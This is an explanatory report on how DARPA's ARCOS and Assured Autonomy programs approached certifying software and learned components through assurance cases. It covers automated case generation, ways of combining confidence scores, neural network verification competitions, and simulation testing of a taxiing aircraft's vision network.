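# Learned components in DARPA's ARCOS and Assured Autonomy programs

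## The two DARPA programs and how they were connected

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran two programs on how to show that complex systems are safe enough to use. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in August 2017, covered drones, driverless vehicles and other machines that contain neural networks or other parts trained on data. Automated Rapid Certification Of Software (ARCOS) opened to proposals in May 2019 and dealt with the slow, mostly manual work of certifying military software in general. Both programs relied on the assurance case, a structured argument that a system has a required property such as safety, but the public descriptions of ARCOS contain little evidence that it set out to certify neural networks.

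### Certification, assurance cases and learned components

Certification is an authority's decision that a system's risk is acceptable. For military software, evaluators read requirements, design documents, test results and analyses, and judge whether together they meet the applicable criteria. An assurance case organizes this material under a main claim about the system in a stated environment. An argument breaks that claim into smaller claims, until each is narrow enough for a piece of evidence, such as a test report or a mathematical proof, to support it directly. The idea arose after several serious accidents, starting with one at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, according to *Using Assurance Cases to Guide Verification and Validation of Research Software* (2024).

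For an unmanned aircraft that taxis to the runway by itself, the top claim might be that the aircraft stays on the pavement. It will if its position data is accurate, the controller corrects any drift in time, and the steering responds to commands. Analysis of the control software can support the second of these claims, and bench tests can support the third. The position data might come from a camera and a neural network that estimates the distance to the centerline. The network is a learned component because its behavior comes from training on data. DARPA calls this a "learning-enabled component", or LEC. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023), a paper that Assured Autonomy funded, uses a similar example, in which an aircraft taxis with learned components as its sensors.

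Reviewers can't check the network the way they check conventional steering code. An engineer writes that code from a written requirement, and a reviewer can trace the requirement to particular lines of code and to the tests that exercise them. Nobody can write down what a centerline looks like in every light and on every surface, so example images take the place of the requirement. Training turns these images into a large set of numbers, and a reviewer can learn almost nothing from those numbers about what the network will do with the next image. Tests still help, but only to the extent that the test images resemble what the aircraft will encounter.

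In its program description, *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA called current machine-learning techniques "inherently unpredictable" and said they lack the mathematics needed to guarantee correctness. It added that existing approaches assume a system stops learning once it is in service. These problems are separate, because a neural network for aircraft taxiing whose weights stay fixed after training satisfies that assumption, but a reviewer still has neither a full requirement nor readable logic to check. Galois, a software-assurance company that took part in the program, wrote in its project description, *Assured Learning*, that civil aviation certification guidelines make it extremely difficult, if not impossible, to use current neural networks in a flight control loop.

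More testing alone does not solve the problem. Neema's presentation to the program's prospective bidders, *Assured Autonomy* (2017), cited a RAND Corporation estimate that traditional testing of self-driving cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

### ARCOS: automating the evaluation of evidence

The complaints about certification in the Department of Defense that led to ARCOS did not concern machine learning. DARPA's *Automated Rapid Certification Of Software* describes human experts who face more evidence than they can absorb, so their reviews are superficial, incomplete or unacceptably late. Evaluators also have to interpret requirements that are often vague, and their different experience and biases lead to inconsistent results. GE Research (2022), which led one ARCOS project, estimated that recertifying a modest code change could take up to a year and cost up to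 $5 million.

The second complaint is that evaluations do not compose. After a component is approved for one aircraft, evaluators must review it and its evidence again for every other system that uses it. DARPA wanted a component's evaluation to serve as evidence in the larger system's assurance case, which would spread the cost of one evaluation over all the systems that use the component.

DARPA divided the remedy into generating, curating and assessing evidence. Generation tools produce evidence automatically for both old and new software. Curation means storing that evidence in a common form with its provenance, the record of where each item came from and who changed it. Assessment means building the assurance case automatically, checking its logic and estimating how much confidence it deserves. Much of the difficulty lies in assessment. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance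 Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), in describing what ARCOS was meant to address, explains that the claims and evidence in most assurance cases are written in ordinary English, so people must still judge whether a given item bears on a given claim.

In DARPA's *Expediting Software Certification for Military Systems, Platforms* (2019), the announcement of May 3, 2019, program manager Ray Richards presented certification as an obstacle to fielding new capabilities quickly. The agency planned to try the tools first on a single software module, then on a set of interacting modules, and finally on a realistic military system. The formal solicitation, numbered HR001119S0057, followed a week later. Its text could not be found, so whether it mentions machine learning remains an open question. The nearest substitute is a detailed summary, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers ask industry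 for new test and measurement to determine system risk* (2019), which contains nothing about learned components. It gives four technical areas:

- evidence generation
- evidence curation
- assurance generation, which covers both building assurance cases and assessing them
- quantitative assessment, in which one contractor supplies progressively harder software on which to measure the others' progress

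The program was to last four years, in phases of 18, 18 and 12 months. The assurance cases were to draw on evidence from tests, simulation and emulation, analysis, and software quality assurance. The list does not exclude neural networks, since engineers can test and simulate them as they can any other software. But it does not address the harder question of how much engineers can infer from a set of passed tests about a network's behavior on images outside the set.

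Artificial intelligence (AI) appears in ARCOS as a tool for certifying systems, which is different from certifying systems that contain AI. GE Research planned to use natural language processing and other AI methods to gather and organize evidence about a complex aerospace system. The contractors' own accounts concern software in general. GrammaTech (2020) announced a four-year, $7.6 million contract to produce traceable certification evidence, and *DesCert* (Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues, 2022) describes an ARCOS project on developing new software together with its evidence.

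C4ISRNET's *DARPA sees automated tools helping streamline software certification* (2024) reported that by June 2024 an official had called the automated evaluation of evidence viable, although DARPA was still working on the capability.

### Assured Autonomy: evidence that depends on conditions

DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017, the day after the date on Neema's briefing. The program addressed cyber-physical systems with at least one learned component. These systems connect software to sensors and to actuators that act on the physical world. The program's goal was "continual assurance". Engineers would provisionally assure safety and correct function at design time, and the system would then monitor and update that assurance in operation as it and its surroundings changed.

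Neema set out four technical areas. The first, design for assurance, was to provide methods for modeling, verifying and testing systems with learned components before deployment. The second, assurance monitoring and control, covered training methods that respect safety constraints and software that monitors the system in operation, for example to detect when incoming data no longer resemble the training data. The third, dynamic assurance, was to turn the assurance case into something a computer could re-evaluate during operation. Contractors in the fourth area would supply vehicles and test problems, and could not work in the other three. DARPA expected two vehicle platforms, to show that the methods did not depend on one kind of vehicle.

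Neema's example platform was an autonomous ship that must obey the international rules for avoiding collisions at sea. In the first phase, the ship would learn to recognize objects by sight. Later it would learn tactics for following an evasive vessel, and the assurance case would have to cover this behavior too. The first two demonstrations would run in simulation and the last on a physical stand-in for the ship.

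Neema's diagrams label ordinary evidence E and "conditional evidence" E′. The briefing never formally defines the second term, but the structure of the program suggests that conditional evidence counts only while its stated conditions hold. Contractors in the first technical area were to deliver both kinds to the team building the assurance case. They might also give the monitoring teams conditions to watch and assumptions to validate, and the monitoring teams would in turn deliver "monitored evidence". For example, a test campaign might show that the taxiing network's errors stay small in daylight on dry pavement. This result supports the claim about staying on the pavement as long as a monitor confirms daylight and a dry surface. After sunset, the claim needs other support. Even formally proved results carry the conditional label in the diagram for the first technical area, which makes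 sense because a proof about a network holds only for the inputs and the model of the world that it assumes.

The briefing also gave targets for each phase:

| Measure | Starting point | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of system verified at design time | 10 or more dimensions | 20 dimensions | 40 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
| Learned components, with their complexity | none | 1–2, low | 2–4, medium | 4–6, high |
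| Computing overhead of monitoring | not available | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Items of conditional evidence in the dynamic assurance case | not available | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | one tenth | one hundredth | one thousandth |

The dimensions are those of the system's state space, roughly the number of quantities needed to describe its condition at a given moment. Neema marked the figures as illustrations and asked bidders to propose measures suited to their own methods, so the figures show DARPA's ambitions and can't be used to judge results. They also indicate how difficult DARPA expected the work to be. The amount of conditional evidence was to grow a hundredfold between the first phase and the last, while the number of learned components grew only from one or two to between four and six. If most of that evidence concerned the learned components, each component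 would need about 200 items of evidence, all with conditions for the system to check as it ran. The monitors were also to use less of the system's computing resources, and the number of physical trials was to fall to between 10 and 100.

The plan allowed 18 months for the first phase and 15 months for each of the others, from 2018 into 2022. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows $15.7 million for the program in fiscal year 2018, $17.5 million in 2019, and a request for $25.6 million in 2020.

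### Documented links and similar aims

Both programs belonged to DARPA's Information Innovation Office, and they overlapped in time, with ARCOS contracts beginning in 2020 and Assured Autonomy scheduled to run into 2022. On May 9, 2022, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, known as DOT&E, published short profiles of both. DOT&E's *ARCOS* (2022) and *Assured Autonomy* (2022) both list William Martin as project lead. Neema had presented Assured Autonomy at the outset, and Richards had managed ARCOS, so the shared leadership came later and does not show that DARPA designed the programs as a pair.

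*Secure, Adaptable, Resilient, and Capable Systems (SARC)*, a set of DARPA slides by Martin, groups both programs under "direct engineering evidence". (The slides give Martin's first name as Brad; this is very probably the same manager.) Assured Autonomy represented evidence about trustworthy machine learning, and ARCOS represented structures that integrate evidence. The slides describe no exchange of tools or results between the programs, and neither program's DARPA page refers to the other, although the division suggests that Assured Autonomy could produce evidence about neural networks for ARCOS to organize and evaluate.

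Galois is the clearest case of a shared contractor, but it did different work in each program. For Assured Autonomy, it worked with Purdue, Rice, Oregon State and the University of Texas at Austin on training neural networks to be provably correct, generating tests for them and monitoring them in operation. For ARCOS, it joined the GE Research team, where David Archer led work on tracking the origin and history of evidence so that users could judge how far to trust it. Such tracking would also matter for a neural network, since its behavior depends on its training data, but GE Research described the task in terms of certification data and did not mention learned components. Brad Martin, the former DARPA manager, joined Galois in 2025 (Galois, *Brad Martin*), too late to have carried methods between the programs while Assured Autonomy was under way.

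There is no known public record of a formal transfer of tools between the programs. ARCOS contractors could still have obtained Assured Autonomy's tools informally, since DARPA promised to make them publicly available and set up a portal for them.

The programs most resemble each other in their interest in generating assurance cases automatically. Neema listed this among the research challenges for Assured Autonomy in 2017, and DARPA's budget document of March 2019 included it in that program's plans, two months before the ARCOS solicitation. Both programs also wanted a way to estimate confidence in an assurance case. A tool that builds a case for a drone with a neural network may therefore have been developed without any contribution from ARCOS. The contract acknowledgment is a safer guide to a paper's program than its subject. *Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components*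 credits Assured Autonomy, while Shankar and colleagues' report on conventional software development identifies its project as part of ARCOS.

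## Building assurance cases automatically

ARCOS split the work of building an assurance case among several projects. DesCert, the project on new software that Shankar and colleagues describe, generated evidence. The RACK database stored it, and the CLARISSA project developed methods and software for arguing from it. Neither of the two CLARISSA case studies described here contained a learned component. Assured Autonomy, not ARCOS, funded a generator that built a case around a neural network, and that case assumed the network was correct.

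### Generating and storing evidence

The DesCert team, from SRI International, Honeywell Research and the University of Washington, tried its tools on a fail-safe module for ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for small rotorcraft. The module watches for six problems: breaches of an altitude limit, a range limit or a boundary on the map, loss of GPS, loss of contact with the ground station, and a low battery. Each has a fixed response. Below one battery threshold the aircraft returns to its launch site, and below a lower one it lands at once. If several problems coincide, the response to the low battery takes priority.

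Engineers wrote these rules in CLEAR, a restricted form of English with precise meanings. One program turned the rules into test inputs with expected outputs and into a mathematical model. A second program, a model checker, searched the model for any sequence of events that would violate a stated property. It verified, for example, that the module cannot stay in its normal state once the battery falls below a threshold. A third check found no contradictions among the rules but flagged combinations of inputs for which the battery rules specified no response. The team attributed these gaps to analyzing each set of rules separately, since another set covers normal flight.

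These methods work because people wrote down every state of the module and every transition between states. The module is conventional software with no learned component. Even so, Shankar and colleagues acknowledge that they had not systematically analyzed the source code or certified the translation from CLEAR to the model checker, and that only one of their tools had gone through formal qualification.

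DesCert then loaded its results into RACK, the Rapid Assurance Curation Kit. GE Aerospace and Galois developed RACK to combine evidence from many sources in one searchable graph, according to the Institute for Software Integrated Systems' *Now Available on the ARCOS Tool Portal*. DesCert kept its reports and code in ordinary files and added descriptions of them to the graph, recording which tool produced a result, from which inputs and on whose behalf. The same relations could connect a network's weights to a training run and a data set. RACK's basic vocabulary was too small for DesCert, so the team had to add its own categories. Evidence about neural networks would probably need a further extension, and even a complete record of the training data would not show whether the data were adequate.

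### Arguing from evidence in CLARISSA

CLARISSA brought together Honeywell, SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and Adelard, a British assurance company. Its method, Assurance 2.0, is stricter than usual practice, in which the subclaims often make the main claim likely without guaranteeing it. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) ask in *Assurance 2.0* that the subclaims guarantee the main claim, and that writers openly mark any step where they can't manage this.

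Much of the reasoning is contained in theories, which are reusable pieces of assurance case that explain why a kind of evidence supports a kind of claim. Bloomfield and Rushby object that engineers now improvise such explanations inside each case. If specialists develop a theory separately, other specialists can review it once and many cases can use it. In *CLARISSA* (2023), Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues compare this to defining a function in a program and calling it wherever it is needed. They also suggest that authorities could certify established theories in advance.

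The method also requires an active search for defeaters, which are recorded reasons to doubt some part of the case. One of the project's examples is a case that a light works because its bulb, switch and wiring are all sound. A possible defeater is that the bulb may soon wear out. The answer is that it is an LED bulb labeled to last 10,000 hours. A refuted defeater stays in the case so a later reviewer with the same worry can find the answer. If a defeater proves valid, the developers must repair the case or the system, or explicitly accept the remaining risk.

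Users describe each claim by an object, a property and an environment so that a computer can check the argument. For example, the object might be "software", the property "correct with respect to its requirements", and the environment the setting in which the software runs. CLARISSA's editor converts the case into a logic program, and the s(CASP) reasoning engine tests whether the top claim follows. The engine can also report contradictions, unresolved defeaters and missing evidence, such as a set of tests with no coverage report. It can't establish that a theory is true of the world, so a case that correctly applied a wrong theory about neural networks could still pass the logical checks. Human evaluators must still attest that each step is justified and each piece of evidence is strong enough.

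ARCOS also funded ARBITER, a tool built from the same elements: claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters. STR's *ARBITER & UPSAT* (2024) lists keeping users from "making stuff up" as one of the tool's design aims.

Varadarajan and colleagues tried CLARISSA on part of ArduCopter that other ARCOS researchers had already implemented and formally verified. The description matches DesCert's fail-safe module, and Varadarajan worked on both projects. The top claim was that the software is fit for purpose. Its three branches followed the Overarching Properties, an approach to certification that asks for three things:

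- **Intent:** the specified behavior is correct and complete, given what people want from the system.
- **Correctness:** the implementation matches the specified behavior.
- **Acceptability:** nothing else in the implementation has an unacceptable effect.

The case used four theories, including one on what a tool can establish by analyzing code without running it. Most of the defeaters concerned weak justifications or missing evidence.

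The second case study was HARDENS, a demonstration of a reactor trip system, the equipment that shuts down a nuclear reactor when readings become dangerous. The system combined formal models with generated and handwritten code, and had no learned component. Bloomfield (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 and Clarisssa tool chain*, reports that ten generic theories could explain the core of the case. For some evidence, the team had only instructions for producing it. The study left out CLARISSA's confidence calculations and did not assess whether the system would be acceptable in a real reactor.

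Bloomfield also describes a tool that assembles possible assurance cases from a top claim, a description of the system, and collections of theories and evidence. A language model helps translate English claims into formal notation, with about 96% accuracy. With automatic assembly, reviewers would spend more of their effort judging the theories, which are the hardest part to supply for neural networks.

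### Why the theory of code coverage does not carry over

One of CLARISSA's theories concerns modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise a program's decisions. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. DO-178C, the main guidance for civil aircraft software, calls for this coverage in the most critical software.

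In DesCert's tests, for example, the aircraft returned to its launch site if the battery level was at least 20% and at most 50%. Three tests are enough for this decision. A level of 20% meets both conditions, 51% fails only the upper limit, and anything under 20% fails only the lower one.

If engineers derive tests from the requirements, and those tests cover every requirement and exercise every decision in the code, the code can contain little that nobody asked for. CLARISSA's theory sets out this reasoning and lists the evidence it needs: tests at several levels, an analysis of how they cover the requirements, and measurements of code coverage. Given this evidence, the theory supports the claim that the code contains no unintended function.

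For a neural network, the same evidence can be complete even though the conclusion is false. The code that runs a trained network mostly multiplies and adds numbers, in the same order for every image, so a handful of images may exercise all of it. If an engineer replaced the trained weights with random numbers, coverage would stay the same, although the network would no longer recognize anything. The weights determine the network's behavior, but MC/DC measures only coverage of the code that processes them. The theory also assumes a complete set of requirements, which a vision network lacks.

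Treating each artificial neuron as a branch does not solve this, because nobody wrote a requirement for an individual neuron. Many neurons output zero below some threshold, so a tester could count how many had switched both on and off, but the count would not show whether a neuron's behavior was intended. MC/DC remains useful for the conventional code around a network, including the code that loads and runs it.

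A replacement theory would have to start from the network's inputs. It would need to justify treating the test images as a fair sample of what the camera will encounter in a stated environment, and specify how many images are needed to establish a given error rate. Mistakes on successive video frames often occur together, so the theory would also have to relate errors per image to obstacles missed per journey. It would then have to relate missed obstacles to the safety of the vehicle. Varadarajan and colleagues note that the percentage of objects a vision system identifies correctly is far removed from a claim about the safety of an autonomous car.

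The theory would also come with standard defeaters, such as weather missing from the test set, test images that leaked into the training data, and images altered by an adversary. CLARISSA can accommodate all of this, since its theories consist of preconditions, required evidence and templates for defeaters. However, Varadarajan and colleagues do not offer a theory for neural networks.

According to the paper's introduction, the US Federal Aviation Administration is beginning to recognize the Overarching Properties as an alternative means of compliance, especially for AI-based and autonomous systems that "do not lend themselves to certification using only traditional DO-178C processes". An applicant could then argue directly for the three properties without meeting a coverage objective that means little for a neural network. But the applicant would still need a complete account of the desired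 behavior to establish intent, and evidence that the network conforms to it to establish correctness. The ArduCopter case involved no neural network, so it did not test this suggestion.

### A generator that included a neural network

Researchers at Vanderbilt University and Raytheon BBN had already tried to automate assurance cases for systems with learned components. Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues credit Assured Autonomy and the Air Force Research Laboratory with supporting the work in *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (2020). They planned to build the generator into Vanderbilt's ALC toolchain, a set of tools for designing cyber-physical systems with learned components. The researchers' institute at Vanderbilt later announced the public portal for ARCOS tools in *ARCOS Tool Portal Now Open*, so Vanderbilt, like Galois, had a connection to both programs.

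The example is a pair of model cars driving in line around an indoor track. The car behind must brake automatically to keep a minimum distance from the leader. Before the generator can start, people turn this requirement into a formal claim, diagram the dependencies among components, and fill in a table of evidence. Each row of the table gives a claim about a component, the kind of test behind it and the assumptions under which it holds. The generator then repeats three operations:

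- **Seal** searches the table for evidence that directly supports the current claim. If the evidence is sufficient, that branch is finished.
- **Expand** applies when Seal fails. It uses the diagrams to split the claim into claims about the components on which it depends.
- **Link** stores finished branches for reuse wherever the same claim comes up again.

If a claim has no sufficient evidence, the generator marks it as orphaned, and the case can't succeed until someone supplies more.

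Seal finds no evidence for the overall braking claim, so Expand splits it into three claims that must all hold: the car detects the obstacle, measures its distance and applies the brakes. The distance claim leads to tests of the laser scanner. The claim that the car applies the brakes leads through claims about wheel slip and speed to tests of a wheel sensor. When both cars are moving, it also leads through claims about position and lane detection to the camera. After six rounds, every branch ends in evidence.

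The obstacle detector is MobileNet V2, a compact neural network for images. According to the table, it detects a car between 0.1 and 1 meter away, and the only evidence for this is software testing. One of the assumptions is that the model's weights "are correct". This could mean that the car has loaded the weights the engineers tested, which a simple file comparison can confirm. It could also mean that the weights produce correct detections, but then the argument is circular, because the case was supposed to show that.

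The worked example also supports its detection claim with too little evidence. Seal does not accept the software testing as sufficient for the claim, so Expand passes the claim on to the camera, and the camera's own tests close the branch. Those tests show that the camera captures an image of the leading car, but not that the network recognizes the car in that image. The branch would close even if the network missed every car. Expand should have required both a working camera and a reliable network.

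Much of the judgment also remained with developers, who had to connect evidence to components, decide when it was sufficient and state its assumptions. For a separate steering network, one assumption was that the model had seen the track before, so the test results are conditional evidence in Assured Autonomy's sense.

A later paper, *Automating Pattern Selection for Assurance Case Development for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ramakrishna, Jin and colleagues, 2022), automated a different manual step, the choice of patterns, which are reusable fragments of assurance cases. Its method searches for the smallest set of patterns that covers the available design documents and evidence. The researchers applied it to a self-driving car in simulation, and the code repository, scope-lab-vu's *AV-Assurance*, reports a significant reduction in time and manual effort. Neither the repository nor the publication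 record names a funder, so it would be wrong to credit the work to either DARPA program. The method can also overlook missing evidence, because a set of patterns can cover every available document even when nobody has produced an essential one, such as a report on tests in fog.

### Combining and weighing confidence

Once a case is complete, the generator and CLARISSA use different rules to calculate confidence. For the generator, experts score each piece of evidence from 0 to 1. For example, they gave the laser scanner 0.8 for precision within 3 meters and 0.5 between 6 and 12 meters. When a claim needs all of its subclaims, the generator gives it the lowest of their scores. CLARISSA's preferred rule adds up the subclaims' doubts, where doubt is 1 minus confidence.

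The results can differ widely. Suppose engineers have confidence of 0.8 in obstacle detection, 0.6 in the distance measurement and 0.7 in the brakes, and are certain that these three subclaims together establish the main claim.

| Rule | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Generator's minimum | lowest of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 | 0.6 |
| CLARISSA's sum of doubts | 1 − (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.3) | 0.1 |

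If the scores are probabilities, the minimum rule and the sum of doubts give the upper and lower bounds, 0.6 and 0.1, on the probability that all three subclaims are true. If the subclaims are independent, that probability is about 0.34. The minimum rule gives the most favorable answer the scores allow, and it ignores the number of subclaims, so ten subclaims at 0.9 still yield 0.9. The sum of doubts would yield zero for those ten. This is safer but harsh, because a long argument about a neural network would need very high confidence at every step to retain any at the top.

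The generator takes the highest score when subclaims are joined by "or", which makes sense for alternative arguments, any one of which would be enough. But Ramakrishna and colleagues also use "or" to join the two operating modes, one with the leading car stationary and the other with both cars moving, although they write that the case needs sufficient evidence in both. With confidence of 0.9 in the first mode and 0.3 in the second, the main claim would receive 0.9. The car must brake safely in both modes, even though it is in only one at a time, so under the generator's own rules the right operator is "and", which gives 0.3.

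Either rule is only as good as the scores that go into it. To judge a single piece of evidence, CLARISSA can use a measure that the statistician I. J. Good developed from wartime codebreaking:

log [P(E|C) / P(E|¬C)]

Here P(E|C) is the probability of seeing the evidence E if the claim C is true, and P(E|¬C) is the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Suppose the claim is that a vision network is reliable enough for braking, and the evidence is that it passed a test. The figures here are again invented. A reliable network would pass with probability 0.95. If the test consists mostly of clear daylight images, an unreliable network might pass with probability 0.8, and the measure is only 0.17, using natural logarithms. If the test is harder and an unreliable network would pass with probability 0.1, the measure is 2.25. For someone who starts with even odds, a pass on the easy test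 raises confidence in the network to about 54%, and a pass on the hard test raises it to about 90%.

The hard part is estimating how often an unreliable network would pass, which requires some knowledge of how such networks fail. In most cases, Bloomfield and Rushby prefer rough grades such as low, medium and high to numerical values. They think the main benefit is having to ask whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false. In their example, engineers had validated a procedure for judging test results on an earlier version of a system, but the requirements had since changed. They conclude that, without more information, the validation has no value for the new version. Retraining a network raises the same problem, because results from the old weights may not hold for the new ones.

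### Assurance cases for AI in US defense, 2025–2026

The Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has since taken up assurance cases for AI systems in general. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers define claims for each system, build cases for them through repeated assessment, and maintain those cases after the system enters service. The top claim is that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risk while operating within its defined scope.

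Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that for deep neural networks there is "typically no formal theory to guarantee behavior", and their framework does not provide one. It lets developers choose the assessment methods and sets no required level of performance. They say the framework needs more detail before programs can apply it. They cite no work from ARCOS or Assured Autonomy.

Automated construction has advanced further for conventional software. Lockheed Martin is piloting ArcCert, a set of tools it began to introduce with DARPA's support. *Transitioning Assurance Case Technology to Production* (Castillo-Effen and Traub, 2026) reports that ArcCert takes in development documents largely automatically and builds assurance cases while work on the software continues. The pilots cover certification under DO-178 and MIL-HDBK-516, the US military's airworthiness criteria. Users report that preparing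 for certification takes less time and effort, though the published summary gives no figures. Castillo-Effen and Traub say they are introducing AI to help with this work, but they do not report using ArcCert to certify a learned component.

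## Evidence about neural networks before deployment

Tools that assemble assurance cases can't produce the evidence that a vision network works. Assured Autonomy funded several ways to produce it before deployment, including mathematical proofs about networks, searches for failures in simulation, and statistical estimates of error. ARCOS does not appear among the funders of this work. Each result holds only under certain conditions, so evaluators need to know those conditions too.

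### Proofs about a network's outputs

A formal verifier takes a trained network, a set of inputs and a limit on the outputs. It tries either to prove that every input in the set produces an output within the limit or to find one that doesn't. Unlike a test, which checks one input at a time, a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so it can support a claim such as "for every input in this set, the estimated distance stays below 1.5 meters".

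The hard part is calculating bounds that are tight enough to be useful. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Consider a tiny network that computes

ReLU(e + 1) − ReLU(e), for e between 0 and 1.

Neither unit receives a negative number, so the output is always (e + 1) − e = 1. The quickest way to bound the output is interval arithmetic, which finds the range of each part separately. The first part lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so the difference lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct, but they can't prove that the output is at most 1.5. The upper bound of 2 assumes that e is 1 in the first part and 0 in the second, which is impossible.

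Linear bound propagation avoids this mistake by keeping each part as a formula in e. The two e's cancel, and the bound is exactly 1. Another remedy, branch-and-bound, splits the range of inputs and bounds the output over each piece. For e between 0 and 0.5, the first part is at most 1.5 and the second at least 0, so the output is at most 1.5. For e between 0.5 and 1, the bound is 2 − 0.5, which is also 1.5, so one split is enough to prove the limit. In a real network, many units receive positive numbers for some inputs and negative numbers for others. The formulas then become approximations, and the number of cases can double with each such unit. If the verifier runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

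*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tools combine both techniques. The competition has run every year since 2020, and *Assured Autonomy (Briefing Charts)* lists a neural network verification competition among the DARPA program's community activities. In 2026, the organizers' funders included a later DARPA program, Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), but not Assured Autonomy.

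Verification problems have grown much larger since Assured Autonomy began. One benchmark, ACAS Xu, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Each has 300 neurons, five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. Checking a single property originally took from seconds to days, and some checks never finished. In 2026 the organizers of the neural network verification competition VNN-COMP allowed 116 seconds for each. The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters. The main track had 24 benchmarks, up from 16 a year earlier, as Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) reported in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

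The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the main track's 3,373 problems, or about 94%. It proved that the property held in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample showing that it did not in the other 1,182. Only 18 problems involved the largest network, so the overall rate is weak evidence of performance at that size. The runner-up, vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool.

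Verifiers also make mistakes. The organizers recorded 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from the fourth-placed tool, one from the winner and none from vibecheck. An assurance case that relies on a proof therefore needs a reason to trust the program that produced it. In the long term, the organizers want verifiers to output proofs that other software can check. Many verifiers also analyze a network as if its arithmetic were exact, but the computer on the aircraft rounds numbers, so a result very close to the limit may not hold there.

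### From pixels to runways

Most of the competition's image benchmarks start from a single picture and let every pixel change slightly. In one of them, each color value can change by 1/255 of its range, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. A proof covers every combination of such changes, but only to that picture. An aircraft's shadow darkens a whole patch of runway by many steps, so the proof doesn't cover the shadowed image. Most of the images it does cover contain faint noise that no camera would produce.

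Engineers can't solve this by allowing larger changes, because the set soon includes images that the network gets wrong, and eventually images in which nobody could find the runway. Ladner and colleagues give figures for networks trained specifically to be provable, which classify small photographs into ten categories. With changes of up to 2/255, one such network classified 83.5% of the photographs correctly, and a verifier could prove that 66.0% would stay correct. For a network of the same design trained for changes of up to 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%.

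Some benchmarks describe physical changes instead. One moves the camera, but only by distances such as a hundredth of a millimeter. Another, for a taxiing aircraft, places an image generator in front of the controller. The generator draws the camera's view from the aircraft's distance to the centerline, its heading and two numbers representing variations in the surroundings. The verifier then has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels, and it can check a range of positions and headings directly. Ladner and colleagues describe 60 such problems. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can draw, so if the generator never learned to draw shadows, the proof does not apply to a runway with a shadow on it.

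HRL Laboratories applied verified learning to a real vehicle in the first phase of Assured Autonomy. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a toolkit that calculates when a network is unsafe to use. HRL first confirmed in simulation that the scenarios it had identified led to unsafe behavior. It then worked with an Army vehicle research center to install the tools on a Polaris MRZR, a light off-road military vehicle. A learned component classified each point measured by LIDAR, a laser scanner, as ground or not ground, so that the vehicle could identify obstacles on its planned path.

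DARPA reported that the method "is verified to satisfy mathematical correctness properties" and performed significantly better than a baseline, but it gave no figures and did not name the properties. Without knowing the properties, an evaluator can't tell which claim the proof supports. For example, a proof that small measurement errors never change a label would show stability. To show that the vehicle won't drive into a rock, HRL would also need evidence that the component does not label rocks as ground, which requires defining a rock in terms of laser points. HRL's proofs concerned mathematical models of its learned components, so the toolkit included a monitor that measured how far the real system departed from its model.

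### Searching for failures in simulation

In simulation-based testing, engineers supply a simulator, a range of conditions and a requirement for the whole system. They don't need a mathematical description of what a runway looks like. The test tool runs the system under many conditions and measures how close each run comes to breaking the requirement. One failure shows that the system doesn't always meet the requirement. Successful runs are evidence that it does only under similar conditions, and only if the simulator is realistic enough.

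*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (Fremont, Chiu and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to TaxiNet, an experimental system that Boeing developed for Assured Autonomy. Its network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centerline. A conventional controller then steers. The study used VerifAI, a toolkit from the University of California, Berkeley, with the X-Plane flight simulator. The National Science Foundation, industry and two DARPA programs, including Assured Autonomy, funded the work.

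The researchers varied the time of day, clouds, rain, and the aircraft's starting heading and position, which could be up to 8 meters to either side of the centerline. The aircraft had to come within 1.5 meters of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay within that distance for the rest of the 30-second run. The researchers chose starting points from which this was always possible. Boeing did not tell the Berkeley team what images the network had trained on, so the team could not aim its tests at known gaps. After the first round, the team learned the training settings, trained its own copy of TaxiNet and repeated the experiments. The published figures come from this copy.

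The aircraft met the requirement in 55.2% of more than 4,000 random runs and left the runway in 9.1%. The network's estimates caused the failures, because the controller always met the requirement when the researchers replayed failures with the true position and heading instead.

The failures also had recognizable causes. TaxiNet performed poorly in the dim light of early morning, and it steered the aircraft off the runway where a crossing runway obscured the markings. Its performance also varied sharply on clear afternoons. The researchers suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which enters the picture shortly after noon. The variation disappeared when they turned off shadows in the simulator, an effect that a proof about tiny pixel changes would not have revealed.

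They then retrained the network with the same number of images as before, but from different mixtures of conditions:

| Training images | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random sample of the test conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
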